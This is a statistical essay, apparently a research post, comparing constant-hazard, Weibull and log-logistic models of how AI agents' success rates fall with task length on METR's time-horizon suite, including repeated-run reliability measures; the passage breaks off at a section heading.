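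Even with repair, however, survival still has a half-life. In this model the hazard is zero at the first step, because a sound run has to pick up an error before it can fail. It then rises and soon levels off, at just under 0.5 percent per step with repair and 3 percent without. After that, survival is exponential in both cases, though repair raises the 50 percent horizon from about 44 steps to about 150. Ord took the good fit of his curve as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. But an agent that repaired most of its mistakes could produce the same kind of curve, so the fit is weak evidence about recovery.

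Direct evidence on how well agents recover is mixed. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample included only failed runs, so it probably left out most runs in which an agent repaired its error. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a task into the smallest possible steps and caught errors as it went. Without repair, even a 50 percent chance of finishing a million steps would require an error rate below one in a million per step. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the task, which people rarely know for a month-long project.

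In METR's data, people succeeded at about 50 percent of tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was actually above 20 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at fixing their earlier mistakes, but he also points out that pooling people of different ability would flatten the curve in the same way.

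### Whether human time counts steps

Ord's model holds only if two hours of human work contain twice as many chances to fail as one hour. In a note for METR, Barry calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty. A clear example is that agents succeed almost as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 80 percent of 2-minute tasks would complete only 0.8^15, or under 4 percent, of 30-minute tasks, which are 15 times as long.

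The relation also varies with the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave ten openly available models 396 tasks and scored how much of each they completed. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A person needs much longer to work through five long documents than one short one, but the extra length may add few new ways for an AI to go wrong.

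Even among tasks of the same kind, some are easier per hour than others, a problem Ord raises in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half the tasks in a suite and 36 hours on the other half. It completes 46 percent of 12-hour tasks overall. Squaring that rate gives a prediction of 21 percent for 24-hour tasks, but the true figure is 32 percent, because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. The hazard is constant within every task but appears to fall in the pooled results.

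### The prediction for Claude Opus 4.6

With a T50 of 12 hours, the constant-hazard model and METR's fitted curve agree at 50 percent by construction and nowhere else.

| Human time of task | Constant-hazard model | METR's log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 33% |
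| 167 hours | 0.006% | 17% |

On a month-long task, the constant-hazard model gives about a 1 in 15,000 chance of success, more than 2,000 times lower than the chance METR's curve gives. The suite has no tasks of that length, so a claim about month-long work at a low success rate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

For tasks shorter than 12 hours, the constant-hazard model predicts higher success rates than the log-logistic model. Its 99 percent horizon is about 10 minutes, compared with 19 seconds or 2 minutes in the log-logistic fits. It predicts an 80 percent horizon (T80) of 3 hours 52 minutes, while METR's measurement is 1 hour 10 minutes. Fitting all agents with a common slope narrows the gap, with 2 hours 41 minutes predicted against 1 hour 35 minutes.

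## Testing whether the failure rate is constant

Claude Opus 4.6's measured 80 percent horizon is less than a third as long as the constant-hazard model predicts. Either the hazard changes with task length or something else changes the shape of the success curve. Fitting a survival curve whose hazard can rise or fall would test the first possibility. This is usually a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than Ord's exponential.

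### The Weibull curve

The curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s is a scale in hours and κ (kappa) is the shape. The hazard rate is (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1). When κ is 1, the last factor disappears and the hazard is 1/s throughout, so the constant-hazard model is the Weibull curve with κ = 1. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls. At κ = 0.5, for example, it is half as high after four hours as after one.

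Setting S(T_p) equal to p gives the conversion between success rates:

T_p / T50 = (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

The ratio of T50 to the time horizon at another success rate is the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/κ. For 80 percent, T50 is 3.1^(1/κ) times T80. The multiple is 3.1 at κ = 1, 6.6 at κ = 0.6 and 21 at κ = 0.37.

A Weibull curve that passes through both of an agent's published horizons therefore has κ below 1 whenever T50 is more than 3.1 times T80. This is true of all of METR's recent results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9 gives a κ of 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 10.3 gives a κ of 0.49.

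### Hamilton's refit of METR's data

In January 2026, Fergus (Gus) Hamilton fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to the individual passes and fails in METR's data, separately for each AI model and for the people METR had timed. He doubted that the hazard could be constant because it rarely is in living things. People, for instance, are much more likely to die in infancy than in the years that follow. In early February he repeated the analysis on newly released data that included Claude Opus 4.5, and his conclusions barely changed.

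κ was below 1 for every model, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, and was 0.37 for humans. Hamilton estimated the uncertainty by resampling individual runs, and resampling whole tasks gave similar results. He set aside the value for GPT-2, which fails too early for the fit to be very informative.

More capable models had longer scales, but their κ was no higher or lower than that of weaker ones. If κ stays constant while s grows, an agent's horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, so progress at 50 percent success carries over to 99 percent. Hamilton warned against relying on this because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and the older models had few successes to fit.

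The human κ of 0.37 suggests a different pattern of failure. If two agents both have a T50 of 12 hours, but one has a κ of 0.6 and the other has the human value, the second completes fewer one-hour tasks (76 percent against 86 percent) but more month-long tasks (16 percent against 3 percent). Hamilton's explanation was that people correct their errors better, so someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes seldom fails later. The human data are weak evidence for this because METR pooled people of different ability.

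Hamilton also tested whether the Weibull curve fits better than METR's log-logistic curve. He used the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a curve on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on fit. Each curve fit better for seven AI models, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. When Barry tested the curves for METR on task families left out of the fit, the Weibull again did about as well as the ordinary log-logistic.

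A near tie is unsurprising because the curves are so close. If both pass through Claude Opus 4.6's T50 and T80, their predicted success rates differ by at most about 3 percentage points on tasks between one second and 30 hours long, the whole range of TH1.1. On one-minute tasks, they predict failure rates of 2.0 and 2.8 percent, and it would take about 2,500 unrelated tasks of that length to tell those rates apart.

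### Ord's retraction

On 4 February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis, writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes as a special case.

That is good evidence that the constant-hazard model doesn't describe METR's success curves well. It is weaker evidence about agents, because they all attempted largely the same tasks, with the same human completion times. Anything in the suite that flattens success curves will lower κ for all of them, so the fourteen low values are far from independent.

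Claude Opus 4.5 also puzzled Ord. It had an excellent T50 but only an average T80, so before seeing the new fits he was "quite sure" that its κ would be closer to the human value. Instead, its κ was similar to that of other agents.

His expectation was reasonable given the log-logistic slopes in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.38 for humans and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same period. With a slope of 0.40, T50 is about 11 times T80, and a Weibull curve with that ratio has a κ of 0.47. The same conversion gives a κ of 0.45 for humans and 0.68 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

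Ord suggested that the data for any one model are noisy. A change in METR's measurements could also explain much of the discrepancy. Those slopes come from METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, on TH1.0. On TH1.1, which METR released days before Hamilton's February update, the model's T50 is only about 7 times its T80. That corresponds to a κ of 0.58, close to the 0.6 or so that Ord saw for most other agents. If Hamilton's update used the new suite, most of the human-like drop-off that Ord expected was already absent from its data.

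### How far the result depends on the tasks

Errors in the human times flatten the success curve, which lowers κ. In the same METR note, Barry also corrected the Weibull curve for these errors. Before the correction, his fit for Claude Opus 4.6 had a T50 of about 11 hours 10 minutes and a T80 of about 1 hour 8 minutes, which implies a κ of 0.50. After it, the T50 was 6 hours 49 minutes and the T80 was 1 hour 14 minutes, which implies a κ of 0.66. Also leaving out METR's public tasks raises the implied κ to 0.74.

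So noise in the human times may account for a third or more of the gap between the fitted κ and 1. The correction is very uncertain, but even the highest of these values is well below 1, the value for a constant hazard.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. This flat stretch probably lowers κ too, because a single κ is fitted to both it and the steeper stretches on either side. A κ fitted only to tasks longer than 30 minutes would probably be higher.

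The constant-hazard model did rather well on a different set of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested it on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Their data covered 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting and sometimes extra software around it. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, counted from when the site published the problem.

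They sorted the problems by human time into six groups and plotted the logarithm of each configuration's success rate against time. A constant hazard gives a straight line that starts at 100 percent success for a task of zero length. Across the 22 configurations with the best coverage, such a line explained a median of 92 percent of the variation between groups (R²). It explained 99 percent for GPT-5.4, the best performer, but only 47 percent for GPT-5.1.

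Holmes and Schmitt then let the line start anywhere. This test is more revealing because a falling hazard makes success drop steeply at first and then level off, so a straight line through the later points would start well below 100 percent. The median starting point was 106 percent, and 18 of the 22 were between 85 and 115 percent. These results show no sign of the high early hazard that Hamilton found in METR's data.

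They also fitted METR's log-logistic curve to the same problems. Claude Opus 4.6 had a T50 of 3 hours 23 minutes, and the strongest models had T80s between 1 hour and 1 hour 21 minutes. Opus 4.6's T50 was therefore about 2.5 to 3.4 times its T80. The ratio was 10.3 on METR's suite, and a constant failure rate would give 3.1.

Six points per model are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and only three or four of the problems were longer than the best models' T50. Project Euler is also an odd choice for testing whether the risk of error is constant, as Holmes and Schmitt acknowledge, because a single insight is often enough to solve a problem. Still, the same agent has a steep success curve on one set of tasks and a shallow one on another. A κ of 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore best treated as a property of agents on METR's suite, and it may not apply to milestones in other fields.

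### The 90 and 99 percent horizons under three curves

The choice of curve matters a great deal at high success rates. All three curves in the table have a T50 of 12 hours. The two-parameter curves, the log-logistic with a slope of 0.59 and the Weibull with a κ of 0.49, also match Claude Opus 4.6's T80 of 1 hour 10 minutes.

| Curve | T80 | T90 | T99 | T99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
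| Log-logistic | 1 hour 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Weibull | 1 hour 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

At a 90 percent success rate, the horizons from the two-parameter curves differ by only three minutes. The log-logistic horizon is 2.7 times as long as the Weibull horizon at 99 percent, and about six times as long at 99.9 percent.

The gap grows because the failure rate falls more slowly on the Weibull curve than on the log-logistic curve as tasks get shorter. On tasks much shorter than T50, the chance of failure is close to (t/T50)^0.59 on the log-logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/T50)^0.49 on the Weibull. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore requires tasks about 50 times shorter on the log-logistic curve and more than 100 times shorter on the Weibull. With a constant hazard, ten times shorter is enough. Between 50 and 80 percent success,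 the failure rate changes by a factor of only 2.5, so the difference in exponents has little effect.

The curves also differ on very long tasks. On a month-long task, the Weibull curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 8 percent chance of success, about half the log-logistic figure. If the hazard were constant instead of falling, the chance would be close to zero.

The published gaps between the two curves are larger than those in the table. Ord reports that the Weibull T99 is a twentieth of the log-logistic T99. Hamilton states that the Weibull horizon at 99.9 percent success is both 10 times and 100 times shorter than the log-logistic one. The figure of 10 was probably meant for 99 percent.

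Gaps this wide can arise only if the two curves already disagree at 80 percent, which may happen when each is fitted separately to all the data. For example, a Weibull with a κ of 0.6 and a log-logistic with a slope of 1 differ by a factor of 1.7 at T80, 12 at T99 and 54 at T99.9. The ratios therefore depend on which two fits are compared. Dividing Claude Opus 4.6's 19 seconds by 20 would give a T99 of one second, which is shorter than the Weibull curve through the model's own horizons implies.

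The T50 and T80 estimates affect T99 more than the choice between the two curves does. With Barry's common-slope estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, T99 is about 1 minute under the Weibull and 2 minutes under the log-logistic, both several times longer than the values in the table. This model's T99 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and the constant-hazard figure of 10 minutes is probably too long, at least for tasks like METR's.

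The week-long tasks reported in November 2026 could mean a T50 of 40 hours. If the curves kept their shapes, every horizon in the table would then be 3.3 times as long. T99 would be about a minute on the log-logistic curve and 24 seconds on the Weibull.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, and Hamilton also considers it the more natural account of how agents fail. Hamilton's main objection to the log-logistic curve is that it makes failure on very short tasks almost impossible. But the Weibull failure rate also shrinks to zero as tasks get shorter, though more slowly, so the same objection applies to it.

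### What a falling hazard was taken to mean

Ord states in the title that hazard rates decline "as a task goes on", and Hamilton wrote that models "get better over time". On this reading, the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task, and an agent that gets past the start will tend to finish.

With a κ of 0.49 and a T50 of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 19 percent chance of failing in the first hour of work. If it had not yet failed, the chance would be 8 percent in the second hour and 3 percent in the twelfth. Under a constant hazard, the chance would be a little under 6 percent in every hour. An agent still on track 36 hours into a 48-hour task would have an 84 percent chance of finishing, compared with 50 percent under a constant hazard.

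If this is right, checking an agent's work would be most valuable early on, when most failures happen. Dividing a long task between several agents would make failure more likely, because each new agent would start again at the high initial hazard. A single agent would complete a 12-hour task 50 percent of the time, but two agents that each did half of it would both succeed only 37 percent of the time.

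A mix of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a κ of 0.53 from simulated data in which each task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others. The analysis above doesn't account for this effect, because it treats the success curve as the history of a single task.

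## Repeating each task to see whether failure belongs to the task or the attempt

An agent that succeeds on 50 percent of two-hour tasks might have a 50 percent chance of success on each one, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail the rest. Its T50 is two hours in both cases, and telling them apart requires running each task several times rather than once.

The table compares these two agents with a mixed case, in which an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time.

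| | Every task succeeds half the time | Half the tasks always succeed | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs both succeed | 25% | 50% | 42% |
| At least one of two succeeds | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| All six runs succeed | 2% | 50% | 34% |
| At least one of six succeeds | 98% | 50% | 66% |

An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time is better for someone who needs one job done correctly every week, provided the job is in that half. If the user can check the result and try again, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task is better.

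### What repeated runs of METR's tasks show

METR saw roughly the mixed case with GPT-5, whose T50 is 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every attempt at about another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run.

If an agent had a 50 percent chance of solving each of these tasks on each run, all six runs would agree on only 3 percent of them, far below two thirds. But six runs are too few to show that an agent will always solve a task. An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task on each run will pass all six 53 percent of the time, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it solved in every run.

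Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated runs across all 26 AI models and all of TH1.1, and found that every run had the same result in 83 percent of model-task pairs. They would have expected about 60 percent if runs were independent and a model had the same chance of success on all tasks that take humans the same time. The expected figure is high because most tasks are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. For example, if a model has a 95 percent chance of success on a task, six independent runs will all succeed 74 percent of the time.

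Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, because METR launches them in batches and a server fault might spoil a whole batch. To check, Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Across all models, same-batch pairs agreed no more than the others, with an estimated excess correlation of −0.04 in TH1.1 and 0.01 in TH1.0. The test would usually miss a true excess of 0.1, and for the strongest TH1.0 models the estimate is too uncertain to be useful. Still, a small batch effect could not produce the pattern METR reports for GPT-5, so most of the agreement probably comes from the tasks.

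Task difficulty doesn't fully explain why a model's repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a difficulty shared by all models, and still had to allow for extra agreement between one model's runs of the same task. A model may have a particular weakness that makes it fail a task that equally capable models can do.

### The all-runs success rate

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents in conversations with a simulated customer, where the agent had to follow a company's rules and use its software. After each conversation, a program compared the company's database with the state it should have been in. GPT-4o, then among the best models for this work, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail section, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task was below 25 percent.

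Yao and colleagues called the all-runs success rate pass^k. It is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so more attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

Wang and colleagues give the usual way to estimate the all-runs rate from a limited number of runs. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for r attempts is

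C(c, r) / C(n, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r runs out of n. Suppose an agent passes four of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six, and both runs passed in 6 of them, so the estimate for two runs is 40 percent. Squaring 4/6 would give 44 percent, which is too high because it lets one successful run count twice. The method assumes that each attempt starts afresh. If an agent's first attempt changes a real customer's account, the second attempt is a different task.

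The rate for a whole benchmark is the average of these estimates over its tasks. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) point out in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* that if the runs of each task are independent, this average can't be lower than the single-run success rate raised to the power r. Differences between tasks raise the average above that minimum and lower pass@k below the value identical tasks would give.

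For two runs, the gap between the all-runs rate and the square of the single-run rate equals the variance of the tasks' success rates. In the mixed case, the gap is 42 − 25 = 17 percentage points. At a 50 percent success rate, the largest possible gap is 25 points, which occurs when each task either always succeeds or always fails. By this measure, GPT-5 is about two thirds of the way from an agent whose failures depend only on the attempt to one whose failures depend only on the task.

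That ratio of two thirds is also the correlation between two runs of the same task, which determines how much repeated runs add to a measurement. By a standard formula, n runs with correlation ρ give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.67, six runs of one task are equivalent to only about 1.4 runs on separate tasks. One of the alternative fits that Barry tried for METR allowed for correlated runs but set the correlation at 0.1, which would make six runs equivalent to four. A correlation of 0.1 looks much too low for tasks near an agent's horizon.

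METR's main fit treats the runs as independent, which is wrong but causes little error in the estimated time horizons. The fit uses each task's average success rate, so extra runs don't give a task more weight.

Some researchers stress how inconsistent agents are. Princeton's tracker of agent reliability reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers. *Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal and colleagues, similarly separates capability (success on a single attempt) from reliability (repeated success). These findings are compatible with METR's. In the mixed case, the agent solves 66 percent of tasks at least once in six runs but only 34 percent all six times. Despite this wide gap, all six runs have the same outcome on about two thirds of the tasks.

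### Requiring four successes out of four

A time horizon can also be based on the chance that all runs of a task succeed. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría calculated one in *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint. According to Zhao, he used METR's published results for individual runs to fit curves for the chance that four runs of a task all succeed. The task length at which this chance is 50 percent was shorter than the ordinary T50 by a factor of 2.33 in TH1.0 and 2.39 in TH1.1, taking the geometric mean over models.

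The two factors are not independent confirmations, because the suites share 155 tasks. But the suites have only 1,707 runs in common, out of about 41,600 in TH1.0 and 24,000 in TH1.1.

The TH1.1 factor would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's T50 of 12 hours to a four-run horizon of about 5 hours, though the factor is an average over models and this model's own figure could differ. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 63 percent of single runs at five-hour tasks. If every five-hour task had that chance of success, four runs would all succeed only 15 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent that defines a four-run horizon.

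We can also calculate what the factor would have been if tasks of the same length didn't differ. Four independent runs all succeed half the time when each has an 84 percent chance, because 0.84^4 is about 0.5. The four-run horizon would then be the ordinary 84 percent horizon. How much shorter that is than T50 depends on the slope of the success curve:

| Slope of the single-run curve | Reduction in T50 if tasks of equal length didn't differ |
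|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times |
| 0.84 (the common slope) | 7 times |
| 0.59 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 17 times |

Merlet Echavarría found a much smaller reduction than any of these. If failure depended entirely on the task, there would be no reduction.

He read the shorter horizon as a reliability gap, which is fair, since a user who needs four successes in a row can count on less than half the advertised length. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the four-run horizon is still about 5 hours, while T80 is only 1 hour 10 minutes. If tasks of the same length were identical, the four-run horizon would be the shorter of the two, because four successes in a row would be a stricter requirement than an 80 percent success rate. But tasks differ. To reach 80 percent on tasks of some length, an agent must be able to do at least 80 percent of them, whereas it can meet the four-run standard even if it fails half of them every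 time. So T80 depends heavily on how many tasks the agent can't do, and an agent with a short T80 may still be quite consistent on the tasks it can do.

The same repeated runs carry some information about whether the hazard changes during a task, though only under further assumptions.

### Moss's model of task difficulty

Differences between tasks are also the basis of Moss's argument that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Moss's model comes from educational testing, like METR's, but it adds a separate difficulty for each task. METR's curve gives an agent the same chance on every task of a given human time. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty is

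difficulty = a constant + a multiple of log(human time) + a residual for that task

The log-odds of success are the agent's ability minus this difficulty, all multiplied by the task's discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. For example, a simple proof that only the stronger pupils can write has higher discrimination than a sum that nearly every pupil gets right.

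Moss estimated the standard deviation of the residuals at 1.51. Converted into time, this means that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder is therefore as difficult as an average 47-minute task, and a ten-minute task that is two standard deviations harder is as difficult as an average task of more than three and a half hours.

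Because of this spread in difficulty, an agent's horizon on typical tasks can differ from its horizon on tasks picked at random. An agent that never fails by chance might solve every task no harder than an average ten-hour task and fail everything harder. On tasks of average difficulty for their length, its horizon is ten hours at every success rate. On random tasks, its T50 is also ten hours, because half of all ten-hour tasks are harder than average. Its 80 percent horizon on random tasks is the length at which only one task in five exceeds its limit. With Moss's spread, that length is 10 hours divided by 4.7^0.84, or about 2 hours 43 minutes. (In a normal distribution, one value in five lies more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.) The 99 percent horizon is only 16 minutes, even though repeated runs of the same task always give the same result.

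Moss's own gap at 80 percent is much wider. The model's two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, which differ by a factor of 26. For Claude Opus 4.5, a METR researcher who replied to the post read the two horizons as about 110 minutes and 5 minutes. METR's published figure is 42 minutes.

The spread in difficulty can't produce a gap that wide by itself. The imaginary agent has the sharpest possible limit, and its two 80 percent horizons differ by a factor of only 3.7. If chance also plays a part, the typical-task horizon is already shorter than T50, and the spread shortens it by a smaller factor. The rest of Moss's gap has to come from elsewhere in the model. One possible source is discrimination, which varies from task to task. On a task with low discrimination, even an agent well above the required level still has a sizeable chance of failing, and averaging over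 such tasks lowers the 80 percent horizon further. In a reply to the post, METR's side noted that a model in which discrimination varies has to average over that variation too.

Moss's model also treats errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. Barry put the typical error in an expert's guess at a factor of about 2.9 (one standard deviation). Removing an error of that size from a spread of 4.7 leaves a spread of 3.1, which would reduce the ratio between the imaginary agent's two horizons from 3.7 to 2.6. These errors therefore matter, especially for tasks that nobody was timed on, but they probably don't explain the whole gap either.

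Moss warned in the post that the model treats human times as known, and predicted that the difference between typical and random tasks would be smaller if the model allowed for errors in those times. In the comments, Moss added that the public data contain too little information to do this well, so the answer would depend mostly on prior assumptions. Moss thought the same was probably true of 80 percent horizons in general.

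METR's researchers consider their success curve close to a curve for random tasks. They predicted that correcting for errors in the human times would make the curve steeper and lengthen T80, and that restricting it to typical tasks would lengthen T80 further. On that view, Claude Opus 4.5's T80 on random tasks is longer than METR's 42 minutes, not as short as 5 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's main model also averages over differences in difficulty, yet its curves for the strongest models stay close to the ordinary log-logistic ones. Averaging over difficulty therefore doesn't have to shorten the 80 percent horizon tenfold, and METR's T80 is a better guide to randomly chosen tasks than Moss's.

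### Which question each number answers

Someone who knows only how long a task takes a person can use METR's T50 and T80 to estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed. For Claude Opus 4.6 and a 12-hour task, that chance is 50 percent. The figure is the same whether failure comes from the task or the attempt, so it suits a person who will delegate many different tasks once each.

A few trial runs of a particular task are a better guide to whether the agent can do it than a horizon is. In the mixed case, an agent that has succeeded once on a task has an 83 percent chance of succeeding again, while an agent that has failed once has a 17 percent chance of succeeding on the next attempt. If every task were a coin flip, both chances would be 50 percent, because the first result would not help predict the second.

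The all-runs success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run, so it is the relevant measure for a company that wants to hand over a recurring job. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in k runs, which is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A typical-task horizon is useful to someone who can tell in advance that a task is no harder than others of its length, and few people can do that reliably.

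Whether failure belongs to the task or the attempt can matter a lot for a milestone such as "AI can do month-long tasks". Extrapolating METR's curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 17 percent chance of completing a month-long task. If the model always succeeds at one in six such tasks and always fails at the rest, ten attempts at each task would still complete only 17 percent of them. If it has a one-in-six chance on every attempt at every task, ten attempts would complete about 84 percent at least once. METR's repeated runs suggest a result nearer the lower figure for tasks of a few hours, but TH1.1 has no month-long tasks to test this on.

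## Measuring how the risk of failure changes within a task

The falling hazard in the Weibull fits could come from mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length, so it doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task, as Ord thought.

### How mixing tasks makes the hazard fall

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 long tasks, half of them easy and half hard. On the easy tasks, its hazard is 0.1 per hour of human time, so it has a 90 percent chance of getting through any given hour. On the hard tasks, the hazard is 1 per hour, so the chance is 37 percent.

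| Hours of work covered | Easy tasks still sound | Hard tasks still sound | Total | Chance of surviving the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 636 | 75% |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 477 | 83% |
| 3 | 370 | 25 | 395 | 87% |

The overall chance of surviving the next hour rises from 64 to 87 percent, although no task becomes safer. It rises because most of the hard tasks fail early, which reduces their share of the remaining tasks from half at the start to 6 percent after three hours. A Weibull curve through the first two hours would have a κ of 0.71, which is within the range fitted to the best AI models.

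Each task in METR's suite has only one length, so tasks don't literally drop out, but the arithmetic is the same. If the one-hour and two-hour tasks have the same mix of easy and hard tasks, the agent passes 64 percent of the one-hour tasks and 48 percent of the two-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, it would pass only 0.64², or about 40 percent, of the two-hour tasks.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, before the Weibull fits existed, but the result is much older in statistics. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan (1963) with first showing that mixing populations with different constant hazards gives a falling hazard overall. In demography, Vaupel and Yashin's *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985) described how the people, animals or machines at highest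 risk die or break down first, so a group's mortality can look very different from that of any of its members.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If the hazard falls within each task, handing over to a fresh agent after an hour lowers the chance of getting through two hours from 48 to 40 percent. If the fall comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, the new agent faces the same hazard as the old one, and the chance stays at 48 percent. Under either explanation, an attempt that is still sound after three hours is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first, though under mixing this is because the task is probably easy.

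### What the success curve leaves open

Zhao worked out which hazards within tasks could produce METR's log-logistic curves. The simplest case is a slope of 1, which is close to the slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, and these hazards vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with an average of 1/T50. The success rate on tasks of length t is then the average of exp(−λt) over all the tasks, which works out as

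S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T50)

This is exactly the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Other distributions of λ give every slope below 1.

In Zhao's model, the hazard within each task can change over time. It follows a Weibull curve with shape k, multiplied by a factor that differs between tasks. A pooled log-logistic success curve with slope β can then come from any k of at least β, because mixing tasks can flatten the curve but never steepen it.

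- If β is below 1, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.
- If β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising.
- If β is above 1, it must be rising.

Claude Opus 4.6's slope of 0.59 is consistent with any k of at least 0.59, and a Weibull fit with a κ of 0.49 shows only that k is at least 0.49. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would not remove the ambiguity about k, so Ord's conclusion doesn't follow even from good fits.

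The rule for slopes above 1 is reliable only if the curve is log-logistic. If all tasks were alike and had a constant hazard, T50 would be 3.1 times T80. Someone who assumed a log-logistic curve would calculate a slope of about 1.2 from that ratio and wrongly conclude that the hazard was rising.

### Comparing one run with two

Repeated runs can provide information that the success curve lacks. Two runs of a one-hour task consist of two first hours, while one run of a two-hour task consists of a first hour and a second hour. If the hazard is constant, the second hour is as risky as the first, so an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. In the example above, the agent passes both runs on 82 percent of the easy one-hour tasks and 14 percent of the hard ones. The average is 48 percent, the same as its success rate on two-hour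 tasks.

If the hazard rises during a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is more likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. Succeeding twice on a one-hour task is then as likely as succeeding once on a task somewhat shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than two hours. The comparison works even though tasks differ in difficulty, because both runs are on the same task.

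In Zhao's model, a task's total hazard after t hours is Z × (t/s)^k, where Z is the task's difficulty and s is a scale in hours. Two runs double the total. Doubling it has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/k), whatever Z is, so

chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If human time is on an axis where each unit is a doubling (a log2 axis), the two-run curve is the one-run curve shifted by 1/k. The shift is one doubling for a constant hazard, less for a rising hazard and more for a falling one. Here is what the formula implies for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12-hour tasks, if its slope is 0.59:

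| Hazard within tasks | Single-run task with the same success rate | Both runs succeed at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Falling as fast as the curve allows (k = 0.59) | 39 hours | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 24 hours | 40% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 17 hours | 45% |
| Each task always or never solved | 12 hours | 50% |

A constant hazard and one with k = 2 differ by only five percentage points here, so the method needs many repeated runs to tell them apart.

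The same reasoning applies to four runs. If the hazard were constant, the horizon for four successes out of four would be shorter than T50 by a factor of 4. Merlet Echavarría found a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, these factors give 1/k values of 0.61 and 0.63, which means the hazard rises during the task.

### Results on METR's runs

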